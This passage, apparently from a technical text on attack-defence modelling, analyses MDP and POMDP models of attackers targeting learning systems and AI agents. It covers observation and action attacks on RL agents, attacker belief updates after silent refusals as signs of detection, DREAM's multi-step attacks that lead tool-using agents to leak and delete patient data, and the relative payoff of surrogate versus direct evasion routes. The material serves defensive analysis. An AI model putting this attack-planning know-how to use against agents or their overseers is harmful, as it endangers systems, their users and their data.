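McMahan and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can find the best attack in polynomial time, so the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The result requires that the victim's rewards take only finitely many values or that the attacker cannot change them. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the policy can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of interactions, provided the attacker can observe what passes between the victim and the environment.

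If a victim on a grid of 100 cells has five possible actions, and the attacker can make any cell look like any other, then the meta-MDP without reward attacks has 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 100 × 5 = 60,100 states, which value iteration can handle easily. But if the victim sees a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible observations, and a method that runs in time polynomial in that number is useless in practice. McMahan and colleagues also cover linear MDPs, the kind that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues studied. If the victim's policy is also linear, the meta-MDP is linear, and the attacker can still find the best attack efficiently.

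They tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid. The victim had 20 steps to travel between opposite corners. It earned 1 for entering the goal and for each further step spent there, and lost 20 each time it entered a lava cell. Without an attack, its best policy had a value of 3. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored regions of the grid. The best observation attack lowered the victim's value to −100 by tricking it into lava, and the best action attack lowered it to −160 by forcing it there. The best state attack lowered it only to 0, because the victim could leave immediately after being placed in lava.

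### Why defence is harder

The attacker's calculation starts from a fixed victim policy, while the defender has to choose a policy knowing that the attacker will adapt to it. McMahan and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other then plays a best response. The defender looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over ν in BR(π) of V₁(π, ν)

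where ν is the attacker's policy, BR(π) is the set of the attacker's best responses to π, and V₁ is the victim's value. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes the one that is worst for the victim.

The victim's best defence depends on the attacker's reward as well as on the available attacks. Suppose the victim can choose action A, which earns 10, or action B, which earns 6. The attacker can replace A with an action that earns 0, but can replace B only with one that earns 5. Against an attacker who wants to cause the most damage, the victim should choose B, which guarantees at least 5. If the attacker instead gains only when the victim's system carries out A, the attacker will leave A alone, so the victim should choose A and earn 10.

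Observation attacks make the defender's problem much harder. The attacker sees the true state, but the victim sees only what the attacker lets through and may need a long history of observations to judge what is happening. Finding a nearly optimal policy against even one fixed attack amounts to solving a partially observable MDP. McMahan and colleagues show that finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

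Finding an optimal defence can be much easier if the victim always sees the true state. When the attacker only wants to minimise the victim's reward, the victim can find an optimal defence in polynomial time, under the same condition on rewards as before. When the task has a fixed number of steps, the victim can also do this against attackers with other goals, as long as it knows those goals. It starts with the last step, works out how the attacker would respond to each action, picks the best action, and repeats this for each earlier step. The victim has no reason to randomise, because the attacker sees its action before deciding whether to interfere. This method considers only policies that depend on the current state and time, and McMahan and colleagues leave open whether a policy that used more of the past could do better.

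In the grid experiment, the defence algorithm found a path between the two unmonitored regions and kept the victim's value at 3 even under the strongest attack. This path was as short as the original one, but on another grid the safe path might be longer. If the attacker can interfere almost everywhere, even the best policy may achieve little. McMahan and colleagues therefore also recommend better detection, which reduces the number of changes an attacker can make unnoticed.

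## What if the attacker cannot see the state and the analyst must guess the probabilities?

An ordinary MDP assumes that the attacker always knows the current state and that the analyst knows every transition probability. But an attacker who gets no answer to a query may not know whether the defender has noticed, and an analyst may not know whether an attack works 10% or 40% of the time. The model should include the attacker's uncertainty because it affects which action the attacker takes, whereas the analyst's uncertainty is about the model itself, and the attacker may not share it.

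### Attackers who act on a belief

Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a network by attacking it with its owner's permission. According to *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), they discover the network's layout piece by piece and don't know how a machine is configured until they scan it. Their tools can also give misleading output (*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, 2025).

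A partially observable MDP (POMDP) represents an attacker who cannot see the state. It adds observations, such as an error message or a scan result, and the probability of each observation in each state. The attacker sees only the observations, so the policy depends on a belief, which gives the probability of being in each state.

After every action, the attacker updates the belief in two steps, which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, call prediction and correction. Prediction accounts for the effect of the action a:

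b̄(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Correction then accounts for the observation o:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / Σ Z(o | s″, a) · b̄(s″)

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, and Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o in state s′ after action a. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible new states s″ and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an attacker queries a model and gets a refusal with no explanation. The defender may have noticed the attack, or an ordinary filter may have rejected the query. Before the query, the attacker thought there was a 5% chance that the defender had noticed. Each query has a 10% chance of alerting a defender who hasn't noticed yet. A defender who has noticed refuses 90% of queries, while the ordinary filter refuses 20%.

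| State | Belief before the query | After prediction | Chance of a refusal | Belief after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Noticed | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

One silent refusal raises the probability of detection from 5% to 43%, and a second would raise it to 81%. If the model had answered the first query, the probability would have fallen to 2%.

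Suppose the attacker has one query left, with an expected reward of 3 if the defender hasn't noticed the attack and a loss of 10 if the defender has. Sending it is worthwhile only if the probability of detection is below 3/13, or about 23%. The probability here is higher, so the attacker should stop. An attacker who skipped the prediction step would calculate a probability of 19% and send the query, at an expected loss of about 2.6. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step.

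In a POMDP, an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides. In one of Chattopadhayay and Halder's test tasks, a scan flags 85% of vulnerable machines but also 10% of hardened ones. The reward is −0.5 for a scan, 20 for a successful exploit and −5 for a failed one, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. To simplify, suppose the attacker can make one exploit attempt on one machine, which initially has a 30% chance of being vulnerable, and the exploit works if it is. Exploiting immediately has an expected reward of 2.5. Scanning first and attacking only if the scan flags the machine has an expected discounted reward of about 4.01, even though the scan doesn't change the machine.

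Beliefs also explain an earlier result. An attacker had two ways to evade a model, one that works 80% of the time and one that works 10%, without knowing which was which. If a method fails once, the probability that it is the better one falls from 50% to 18%, so the attacker should try the other. If that fails too, the probabilities return to 50% each. Switching after every failure is therefore the best policy, and its value of 9.17 is close to the 9.76 of an attacker who knows which method is better. If each failure also has a 50% chance of getting the attacker shut out, the two values fall to 6.40 and 8.79, so not knowing which method is better lowers the attacker's value by about four times as much as before.

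POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs, because the attacker needs a plan for every possible belief, not just for every state. If the attack has no time limit, no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier work had to model each machine in a network as a separate POMDP. Separate models leave out much of what makes an attack multi-stage, such as using a password from one machine on another.

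An analyst can sometimes avoid the POMDP by assuming that the attacker sees everything, which gives an upper limit on the value of the attack. A defence that succeeds against a fully informed attacker also succeeds against one who sees less. Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, make a similar assumption about the attacker in a game where the defender sees only some of the attacker's moves.

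### DREAM and the testing of AI agents

*DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a POMDP to describe attacks on AI agents with access to tools such as databases and file systems. Each attack can cross several simulated environments. In one example, the attacker asked for a list of gene-therapy patients, supposedly for a weekly audit, and later used a patient ID from the list to get that patient's genetic data deleted.

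The hidden state includes the target's files, internal logic and security settings. What Lu and colleagues call the belief state is a structured list of things the attacker has found, such as user IDs, passwords and file paths. After each successful step, a language model reads the target's response and adds any new items, K, to the list:

b(t+1) = b(t) ∪ K(t+1)

This list contains no probabilities, so it isn't a belief in the usual sense. The update never removes anything, so a password stays on the list even if the owner has changed it. A failed step doesn't change the list, whereas the silent refusal in the earlier example was strong evidence of detection.

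*PABU* (2026) gives a practical reason for such substitutes. The transition probabilities and the ideal way to summarise the past are both unknown, so standard language-model agents work from the full text of what has happened. Chattopadhayay and Halder instead use a separate program to calculate the belief and show the language model only that belief. They report better decisions, but ran only two of their six planned comparisons because of cost. Their method also requires the transition and observation probabilities, which an outside attacker rarely has.

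DREAM builds its attacks from a library of 1,986 short attacks covering 349 environments. Some gather information, some change the target to create a weakness, and others do the actual damage. At each step, a program finds 20 to 30 candidates that suit the current list and picks the one with the highest score:

V(b, a) = w₁ · Score(a) + w₂ · EntityUsage(b, a) + w₃ · StrategicBonus(a)

Score(a) reflects how often the attack worked in earlier tests and how much harm it did. EntityUsage is the share of the required information that the attacker already has, so it is 0.5 if the attack needs a user ID and a password and the attacker has only the ID. StrategicBonus rewards milestones such as entering a new environment. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each part. After repeated failures, the program returns to an earlier step and tries something else.

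The formula doesn't calculate expected future rewards, and the search uses no transition probabilities. DREAM therefore describes the problem as a POMDP but doesn't solve the POMDP. A heuristic search can miss the best attack, so the results give only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve in these environments. Lu and colleagues instead claim that the search approximates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability.

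Lu and colleagues tested each of 12 agents with 100 attacks, which were planned to take one to five steps. On average, 67.5% of attempted steps succeeded, with rates ranging from 24% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% against Qwen3-235B. According to the abstract, over 68% of long attacks got past the defences, but the formula in the appendix counts individual steps. If each step independently had a 67.5% chance of success and the attacker had one attempt at each, only 14% of five-step attacks would succeed.

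They also report that five-step attacks across five environments are 4.8 times as severe as static tests suggest. This figure appears to come from a comparison with the formula 1.19ⁿ for n steps, which gives only about 2.4 for five. The severity score adds up the discounted rewards of all steps, so five equally harmful steps could score almost five times as much as one. The one-step group also includes failed first attempts, which lower its average, while a failed longer attack counts only as far as its longest successful part. The results show that these agents often helped with harmful requests when an attacker spread them over several steps, but they are weaker evidence that each step makes the next one more damaging.

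### Where the probabilities come from

Even an analyst who models the attacker's beliefs correctly still needs transition probabilities. These usually come from four sources, each with its own bias.

| Source | What it measures | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Opinions about typical systems | Misses what is unusual about this victim |
| Severity scores | How easy and harmful a flaw is, on a rating scale | A rating is not a success rate |
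| Incident records | Attacks that somebody noticed and reported | Most failed attempts are missing |
| Experiments | Success against a particular victim under test conditions | May not apply to other victims or to active defenders |

Khakpour and Parker start from CVSS severity scores, which have the problems described earlier for Podtopelny's models. The bias in incident records can be just as large. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeed, and a database records half of the successes but only 5% of the failures. It contains ten successes and four failures, so an analyst using it would estimate a success rate of 71% instead of 20%.

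*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) uses two of these sources to model an attack on an electricity network. The model has nine states, from the start of a phishing campaign to control of grid equipment. One version takes its hourly probabilities from published research and expert opinion. For example, once an employee has followed a link to a malicious website, the attack has a 22% chance of moving forward, a 65% chance of being detected and a 13% chance of staying in the same state.

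Outkin and colleagues call these numbers rough approximations. They describe average security practice, vary considerably between defenders and go out of date as attacks and defences improve. Errors in them affect the result. With the published numbers, an attacker has about a 4% chance of reaching the final state undetected. If the 22% were really 44%, with detection correspondingly less likely, this chance would double to about 8%.

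Another version estimates the probability of detecting a technique from MITRE's tests of twelve vendors' security products, as the number of vendors whose products detected it divided by twelve. But if six products always detect a technique and six never do, a second attempt against the same defender has the same outcome as the first. A model that gives each attempt an independent 50% chance of detection would predict that defenders catch 87.5% of attackers who try three times, when the true figure is still 50%.

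Combining sources can help when data are scarce. Zhumangaliyeva, Kydyralina and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Determination of Information System Security Parameters Based on Attack Graphs*, use security logs to estimate the probabilities of the steps recorded there, and ask experts for a range where the logs contain little. They also update the estimates as conditions change. They demonstrated the approach on an ordinary company network, but it suits machine learning, where an analyst can measure some probabilities directly and has to guess others.

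Experiments are the best source of probabilities for attacks on the model itself, but the results depend heavily on the victim model. In tests by Domico and colleagues, the same attack method succeeded on between 28% and 64% of test images, depending on the victim model and the set of images. An analyst who took a single number from such a study would be more confident than the evidence justifies.

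### How much error changes the best attack?

The analyst may need only rough probabilities to identify the best attack. In the two-route example, the attacker can attack a model directly or build a surrogate first. The table shows how far each probability would have to change before the other route became better, with γ = 0.9 and everything else as before. Any change in the chance of success or of being blocked is offset by an equal and opposite change in the chance of being free to try again.

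| Probability | Original value | No costs: surrogate route is best unless it is | Building cost of 2: direct route is best unless it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of a direct attack | 0.3 | Above about 0.66 | Below about 0.17 |
| Getting blocked in a direct attack | 0.2 | Below about 0.03 | Above about 0.44 |
| Success in building the surrogate | 0.5 | Below about 0.16 | Above about 0.75 |

These thresholds determine how much data the analyst needs. Suppose 6 of 20 direct test attacks succeed. The estimated success rate is 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.54. Without costs, 20 attempts are enough to identify the surrogate route as the better one, because the whole interval is below the threshold of 0.66. A building cost of 2 lowers the threshold to 0.17, which is inside the interval, so more attempts are needed. If 15 of 50 attempts succeeded, the interval would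 start just above 0.17, which would favour the direct route.

### Planning for a range of probabilities

Changing one probability at a time can miss the effect of several errors together. An interval MDP avoids this by giving each transition a lowest and a highest possible probability. It is a simple kind of robust MDP, a model that allows for a whole set of transition probabilities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain how to adapt value iteration to such models. For an attacker who wants to be sure of a minimum reward, the equation becomes

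V(s) = max over a of min over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the minimum is over all the transition probabilities that the ranges allow. Replacing this minimum with a maximum gives the optimistic value. Work on robust MDPs usually focuses on the minimum, but a defender needs the optimistic value, because the attacker cannot gain more than this if the ranges are correct.

Suppose a direct attack succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, gets the attacker blocked with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and leaves the attacker free to try again with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. To find the optimistic value, the analyst starts with the three lowest probabilities, which add up to 0.6, and assigns the remaining 0.4 to the best outcomes first. Success gets 0.2, which raises it to its maximum of 0.4, and trying again gets the other 0.2. The probabilities are then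 0.4 for success, 0.5 for trying again and 0.1 for being blocked, and the direct attack has a value of 7.27. For the pessimistic value, the analyst assigns the remaining 0.4 to the worst outcomes first, which gives 0.2 for success, 0.5 for trying again and 0.3 for being blocked, and a value of 3.64.

Without costs, the surrogate route is worth 7.57, so it is better than the direct route anywhere in these ranges. With a building cost of 2, it is worth 3.93, so either route could be better.

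Checking only the attacker's worst and best cases can mislead the analyst about which route is better. Suppose building the surrogate also succeeds with a probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. With the building cost of 2, the surrogate route is then worth between 1.34 and 5.24. The direct route is better when all the probabilities are at their worst for the attacker (3.64 compared with 1.34) and when they are all at their best (7.27 compared with 5.24). But the surrogate route is better (5.24 compared with 3.64) when direct attacks are as hard as possible and building is as easy as possible.

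Interval MDPs also assume that each action's probabilities can vary independently of the others. This is often wrong, because a victim that is hard to attack directly is probably also harder to attack with a surrogate. Suppose, still with a building cost of 2, that the victim is either hardened or ordinary:

| Victim | Success of a direct attack | Success with a surrogate | Value of the direct route | Value of the surrogate route |
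|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 0.15 | 0.5 | 3.61 | 3.24 |
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.9 | 6.57 | 4.07 |

The direct route is better against both victims. An interval MDP would also allow a victim that combines the hardened model's 0.15 with the ordinary model's 0.9. Against that victim the surrogate route would be better, at 4.07 compared with 3.61, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that either route could be better.

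Suilen and colleagues explain that linked ranges can make the calculation NP-hard. If there are only a few possible victims, however, the analyst can solve a separate MDP for each to find what an attacker who knows the victim would do. If the attacker doesn't know which victim it faces, the same set of MDPs becomes a POMDP in which the victim's type is the hidden part of the state. The attacker can then learn from failed attempts, as in the example with two evasion methods.

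### Has anyone tested these models?

Using ranges of probabilities accounts for wrong guesses, but a model can also leave out an action that attackers use or have the wrong goal for the attacker. To find these errors, the analyst has to compare the model with attacks that were not used to build it.

The tests of staged models described so far don't do this. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, wrote their rules for the scenarios they tested. Lu and colleagues ran their attacks in simulated environments and left tests on real deployments to future work.

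Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues came closer by checking their test for vulnerability to poisoned rewards against the results of actual attacks. But they checked it against only one kind of attack on simulated tasks, not a plan with several stages.

In a fair test, the analyst would publish the states, actions, probabilities and rewards in advance. A red team that had not seen the model would then attack the system and record every attempt, including the failures. If the team used a move or an order of steps that the model doesn't allow, the analyst would need to correct the states or actions.

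The analyst could check the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the step succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. A forecast of 0.5 for every step always scores 0.25. The model should score lower than that, and also lower than a forecast that uses the average success rate for every step.

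Whether the team's choice of route counts against the model depends on what the analyst claims the model does. If it is supposed to describe the worst case, a team that earns less than the calculated value doesn't contradict it, but teams that consistently earn more do. If it is supposed to predict behaviour, it should predict the team's route more often than a simple rule such as "take the shortest route". The analyst should also change a defence and repeat the test, because a model that fits past attacks may still be wrong about how attackers will respond to the change.

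Such tests need many attacks. In the two-route example, an attacker who keeps trying the direct route eventually succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 94% for the surrogate route. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level would require about 23 operations per route. Few organisations could pay human red teams for 46 operations, but AI agents might make this affordable. At the median of $168 per run in AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, 46 runs would cost about $7,700. The results would apply to human attackers only if their skills and choices were similar to the agents'.

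An analyst could run an easier but more limited test with records, by building a model from the ATLAS cases up to a certain date and checking whether it allows the sequences of steps in later cases. This would test the model's states and actions, but not its probabilities.

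## Which questions of attack and defence can a solved model answer?

Solving an attack MDP gives a best action and a value for every state. An analyst can read some answers directly from these and get others by solving the model again with a different reward or probability. The table shows six answers for the two-route example, in which an attacker either attacks a model directly or builds a surrogate first.

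| Question | Quantity | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attack succeed? | Greatest probability of ever reaching the goal | 94%, with a surrogate |
| How long does it take? | Expected steps until the attack ends | 3.2 with a surrogate, 2 if direct |
| What does it cost? | Expected total cost | 4 with a surrogate, if each building step costs 2 |
| Which route will the attacker take? | Action with the highest value in each state | Surrogate (7.57 against 5.45) |
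| When does attacking stop paying? | Cost at which the best value falls to zero | 3 on every step |
| Which step should the defender harden? | Fall in the attacker's value when that step gets harder | Building the surrogate |

The probability, time and cost are undiscounted, while the other answers use γ = 0.9. This difference in discounting matters most when choosing what to harden. Suppose the defender can halve one of the three success probabilities, and the attacker can retry after any attempt that the hardening blocks.

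| Halved chance of success | Attacker's value at γ = 0.9 | Greatest probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 94% |
| Direct attack | 7.57 | 94% |
| Building the surrogate | 6.40 | 94% |
| Attack using the surrogate | 6.48 | 89% |

Making the surrogate harder to build lowers the attacker's value most, but it does not change whether a patient attacker eventually succeeds, because the attacker runs no risk of being blocked while building it. A defender who needs to delay the attack should therefore make the surrogate harder to build, while one worried about a patient attacker should make the model more resistant to inputs crafted on a surrogate.

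### Probabilistic model checking

Jha and colleagues used a model checker to find attacks that violate a security property. A probabilistic model checker also calculates how likely an event is if the attacker acts optimally. The analyst describes the states, actions and probabilities, and writes the question as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time.

To find the greatest probability of success, the program assigns 1 to the goal and 0 to every state from which the attacker can't reach it. Each remaining state must have a probability at least as high as the average that any available action leads to. The answer is the smallest set of numbers that meets all these conditions. If x is the probability at the start of the two-route example and y the probability once the attacker has a surrogate, the conditions are

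x ≥ 0.3 + 0.5x, x ≥ 0.5y + 0.5x and y ≥ 0.8 + 0.15y.

The last condition gives y ≈ 0.94. x must be at least 0.6 for the direct route and at least y for the surrogate route, so x is also about 0.94. The program can find these numbers by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such conditions, or by value iteration. The best action in each state is the one that leads towards the goal and whose condition holds with equality.

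A deadline changes both the attacker's chance of success and the best plan. An attacker with one step has a 30% chance of success, which rises to 55% with two steps, 73.5% with three and 89% with five. The attacker should start by building a surrogate unless only one step remains. An owner who regularly replaces the model to make old surrogates useless can use this calculation to decide how often to replace it.

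If the defender also acts during the attack, the model becomes a game. Khakpour and Parker start with an attack graph from MulVAL, turn it into an MDP for the attacker, and combine this with rules for the defender's reactions. They then put questions to PRISM-games, a model checker for such games, in a logic called rPATL. For example, the formula

⟨⟨defender⟩⟩ P<0.1 [F compromised]

asks whether the defender has a strategy that keeps the probability of a compromise below 0.1 whatever the attacker does. F means "eventually". If the answer is yes, the program can also produce the strategy. Other formulas set a limit on the expected cost up to a certain event. For attacks, that event should be the end of the operation instead of the goal, since a blocked attacker never reaches the goal.

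These formulas contain no discount factor, but an analyst can replace γ = 0.9 with a 10% chance that the operation ends for some outside reason after each step that leaves it unfinished. The highest probability of success in the two-route example is then 75.7%, the value of 7.57 divided by the reward of 10.

Defenders rarely see everything the attacker does, and Khakpour and Parker knew of no practical tool for games with that limitation, so they convert such a game into one where both sides see everything. They prove that the resulting defence also works in the original game, but only for certain properties and only if the defender can observe whatever triggers a countermeasure.

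Tavolato, Luh and Eresheim (2022), in *Formalizing Real-world Threat Scenarios*, ask how likely an attacker with a given goal and profile is to succeed, and how much a smaller defence budget would weaken the defender. In their model, an attacker can take an action only if they have enough skill and money, have completed any necessary earlier steps, and already know about the part of the system they are targeting. The attacker also has a limited stock of "initiative" and gives up when it runs out. An analyst can change the attacker's skill or the defender's budget and run the same query again. Phetmanee et al. (2025) extend this kind of checking to games repeated over many rounds, and their results include the minimum probability of compromise and the minimum expected cost.

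### Judging a defence after the attacker adapts

Measuring a defence by how much it hurts attackers on their preferred route overstates its benefit if they can switch. The table compares several defences in the two-route example at γ = 0.9. The last column gives the chance of eventual success on the route the attacker chooses.

| Defence | Surrogate route | Direct route | Attacker's choice | Eventual success |
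|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 5.45 | Surrogate | 94% |
| Direct attacks succeed 15% of the time instead of 30% | 7.57 | 3.61 | Surrogate | 94% |
| Building succeeds 20% of the time instead of 50% | 5.95 | 5.45 | Surrogate | 94% |
| Building succeeds 10% of the time | 4.38 | 5.45 | Direct | 60% |
| Building 10% and direct attacks 15% | 4.38 | 3.61 | Surrogate | 94% |

Hardening the direct route alone doesn't lower the attacker's value, because the attacker wasn't going to use that route. Cutting the chance of building a surrogate to 0.2 lowers the value to 5.95. Cutting it to 0.1 lowers the value only to 5.45, because the attacker switches to the direct route. Reducing the chance below about 0.16 therefore has no further effect unless the defender also hardens the direct route. When the chance is 0.1, hardening the direct route lowers the value by another 1.07, to 4.38.

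The last column complicates this, because adding the second defence raises the chance of eventual success from 60% to 94%. The attacker returns to the surrogate route, which is slow but rarely gets an attacker blocked. Whether the defender should add the second defence depends on what γ represents. If γ describes only the attacker's impatience, and the defender loses the same amount however late the attack succeeds, the extra defence makes things worse. If γ represents a 10% risk per step that something else ends the operation, the extra defence helps, because it lowers the actual chance of success from 55% to 44%.

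In the example from Tavolato and colleagues, the attacker can also get around a defence. The attacker researches the target, gains access and then destroys data. Research from open sources succeeds 80% of the time, phishing 60% and encrypting the data 30%, so an attacker who tries each step once succeeds 14.4% of the time. If the defender stops all phishing, the attacker can instead guess passwords or connect to a remote server, each of which succeeds 50% of the time. The attacker's overall chance of success then falls only to 12%.

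Rules for ranking software patches often score each flaw separately. In *CyGATE*, Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025) calculate the expected loss from a flaw by multiplying the business value of the affected system, the share of that value at risk, and the likelihood that someone exploits the flaw. They divide this loss by the cost of patching and adjust the result for recent attacks, among other things. In the two-route example, if past attacks used the surrogate route, the direct route would get a low likelihood of exploitation, even though attackers could switch to it once the surrogate route was hardened. Jiang and colleagues allow for changing behaviour by simulating an attacker who updates beliefs about which flaws the defender has patched. They describe the contest as primarily zero-sum. In a strictly zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses, but here the attacker's payoff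 also includes the costs of attacks and detection, and the defender's includes the cost of countermeasures, so the two don't add up to zero. The defence that lowers the attacker's payoff most is therefore not necessarily the best.

Replaying recorded attacks against a new defence has the same weakness as scoring by past attacks. Suppose every recorded attacker built a surrogate, and the defender can adopt only one of two measures. Restricting the model's outputs would cut the chance of building a surrogate from 0.5 to 0.1. An input check would catch 40% of the altered inputs that would otherwise fool the model, whichever route the attacker took, and block the sender.

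| Measure | Value if attackers repeat the old route | Value after they adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict outputs | 4.38 | 5.45 |
| Check inputs | 4.54 | 4.54 |

In a replay, restricting outputs does better than the input check, but the input check does better against attackers who adapt. The input check has the lower average once more than about 15% of attackers switch from the old route. Records can still show how a defence performs against attackers who are slow to change their tools, but to compare defences, the analyst has to solve the model again for each one.

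### When the defender commits first

Solving the model for every defence and choosing the best result amounts to a Stackelberg game, with the same order of play as in McMahan and colleagues' defence of a learned agent. If the defender chooses a defence x to minimise the attacker's value, the problem is

min over x of max over π of V(π, x).

Here, π is the attacker's policy in the MDP that x creates. Researchers call such problems bilevel because one optimisation contains another. The inner problem is an ordinary MDP, but the number of possible defences can grow very quickly. For example, there are 142,506 ways to place five sensors in 30 possible locations.

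*Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks* (Zhao, An and Kiekintveld, 2016) presents an early MDP model of a targeted phishing attacker. In the model, an organisation can set a different email filter for each employee. A stricter filter stops more malicious emails but also more normal ones. The attacker wants a credential, such as a password, that several employees may be able to reach. The state is the set of employees whom the attacker has neither alerted nor compromised, and the actions are to email one of them or stop.

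Let x be the chance that a malicious email passes the filter, a the chance that the employee falls for it, and k the chance that this employee can reach the credential. If the credential is worth L to the attacker and each email costs c, the attacker is prepared to target the employee if and only if

x · a · k · L > c.

For example, with a = 0.4, k = 0.5, L = 12 and c = 1, targeting this employee is worthwhile only if more than about 42% of malicious emails pass the filter. The attacker needs an average of 1.25 emails to get one through at a pass rate of 80%, and two at 50%. At either rate, the attacker keeps sending until one arrives, so the chance of losing the credential through this employee is a · k, or 20%. Reducing the pass rate from 80% to 50% therefore only delays this attacker and adds to their expense. At 40%, the attacker would have to spend 2.5 on average for an expected gain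 of 2.4, so they would have no reason to target this employee and the risk would be removed.

The defender's problem therefore reduces to choosing, for each employee, either a filter strict enough to deter the attacker or the best filter for ordinary email. Zhao and colleagues solved cases with 70 employees in 23 seconds. With several credentials, the problem no longer simplifies this way and takes longer to solve.

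Whenever targeted attacks were possible, the method did better than both the best single filter setting for everyone and an earlier personalised method that ignores the order and outcome of the attacks. When the chance of a targeted attack in the period was above 50%, the earlier personalised method did worse than the single setting, so a wrong assumption about the attacker cancelled the benefit of personalisation. The new method still did better than both with errors of up to 10% in the estimated costs or in employees' susceptibility. However, the tests used randomly generated values, and an organisation that sets a filter exactly at the point of deterrence will fail to deter an attacker whose costs are slightly lower than estimated.

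*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies where to put sensors in a network that an attacker has already entered. The defender doesn't know the attacker's position and treats every possible starting point as equally likely. The attacker moves along an attack graph until the defender returns at a random time, and a sensor catches the attacker if they reach its node. In the experiments, the attacker averages two moves per unit of time and the defender averages one return, so the attacker has a 2/3 chance of completing each further step before the defender returns. A route of two steps without sensors therefore succeeds 44.4% of the time, and a route of five steps 13.2%.

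With these assumptions, an attacker who knows where the sensors are takes the shortest route that avoids them. The state also records how many steps the attacker has taken, but this makes no difference because the chance of completing the next step is always the same. Placing the sensors is the difficult part. To do this, Kouam and Rass combine the attacker's linear program with yes-or-no variables for the defender. The printed transition rule needs care in programming because it leaves the attacker in place after an unsuccessful step and free to try again, so an attacker on any route without sensors would eventually succeed. In the proof and the reported probabilities, an unsuccessful step instead ends the round.

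The study compares three kinds of attacker. One knows the sensor positions, one has no information and considers every placement equally likely, and one has beliefs that the defender has influenced through deception. The tests used attack graphs of two robots and of Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. The table shows the attacker's chance of success against five sensors on the two larger graphs.

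| System | Nodes and connections | Sensors on the shortest paths | Optimised sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100, a mobile robot | 16 and 24 | 0.167 | 0.025 |
| Unguard | 33 and 57 | 0.275 | 0.09 |

On the MiR100 graph, many routes pass through the same few nodes, and the best placement of defences was the same for all three attackers. Unguard has four largely separate lines of attack, so the best placement depended on what the attacker knew. Guarding only the shortest path helped little there because the attacker could use a parallel one. The optimised defence favoured shared components, such as a database that lay on two lines of attack.

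Some of the improvement comes from the assumption about starting points, since a sensor also catches an attacker who starts on its node. The MiR100 graph has only 12 nodes that are not targets, so if the attacker can start on any of them, five sensors catch the attacker immediately in 5 of 12 cases. Kouam and Rass acknowledge that real sensors miss some attacks and that a real defender could learn from alerts, unlike the defender in their model.

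The results for an attacker without information are also optimistic because the defender chooses the sensors after working out which route the attacker will take. In a small example from the paper, the attacker has two short routes that each succeed 80% of the time without a sensor and a longer one that succeeds 35% of the time. The defender has one sensor. An attacker who knows where it is succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender can predict which short route an uninformed attacker will choose, the attacker never succeeds. But if the attacker picks between the short routes at random, guarding one of them reduces the chance of success only to 40%.

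The defender can also limit the attacker's chance of success to 40% without any prediction, by placing the sensor at random on one of the short routes and keeping its position secret. This works even if the attacker knows the probability of each placement. Kouam and Rass exclude random placement because they consider it hard to implement, but in this example excluding it doubles an informed attacker's chance of success.

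### Query limits, data checks and access control

All these studies concern ordinary computer networks, so their numbers don't measure how well a defence protects a machine-learning system. Some of their reasoning still applies to such systems if the attacker has similar options.

A limit on queries per day resembles the email filter, because an attacker who can wait will eventually send as many queries as needed. It lowers the value of the attack to someone impatient and may deter someone who pays for each day of work. A limit on total queries works more like a deadline. In the two-route example, if each step used one query, a limit of two would hold the attacker to a 55% chance of success. If the attacker can open new accounts, however, the total limit only adds a cost, and the analyst should calculate whether that cost makes the attack unprofitable. Query limits also don't prevent an attacker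 from training a surrogate on other data, as a red team did when it used open data to build one for attacking a face-identification service.

Checks on training data resemble the email filter even more closely. If a supplier can resubmit poisoned data after every rejection, a moderately stricter check may only delay the attack. If the supplier is shut out after the first rejection, a stricter check also lowers the chance that the attack succeeds. In the phishing example with a 50% pass rate, the same rule would halve the chance of losing the credential, from 20% to 10%. It would not change the 42% threshold at which the attack becomes worthwhile, because each retry has the same odds and payoffs as the first attempt.

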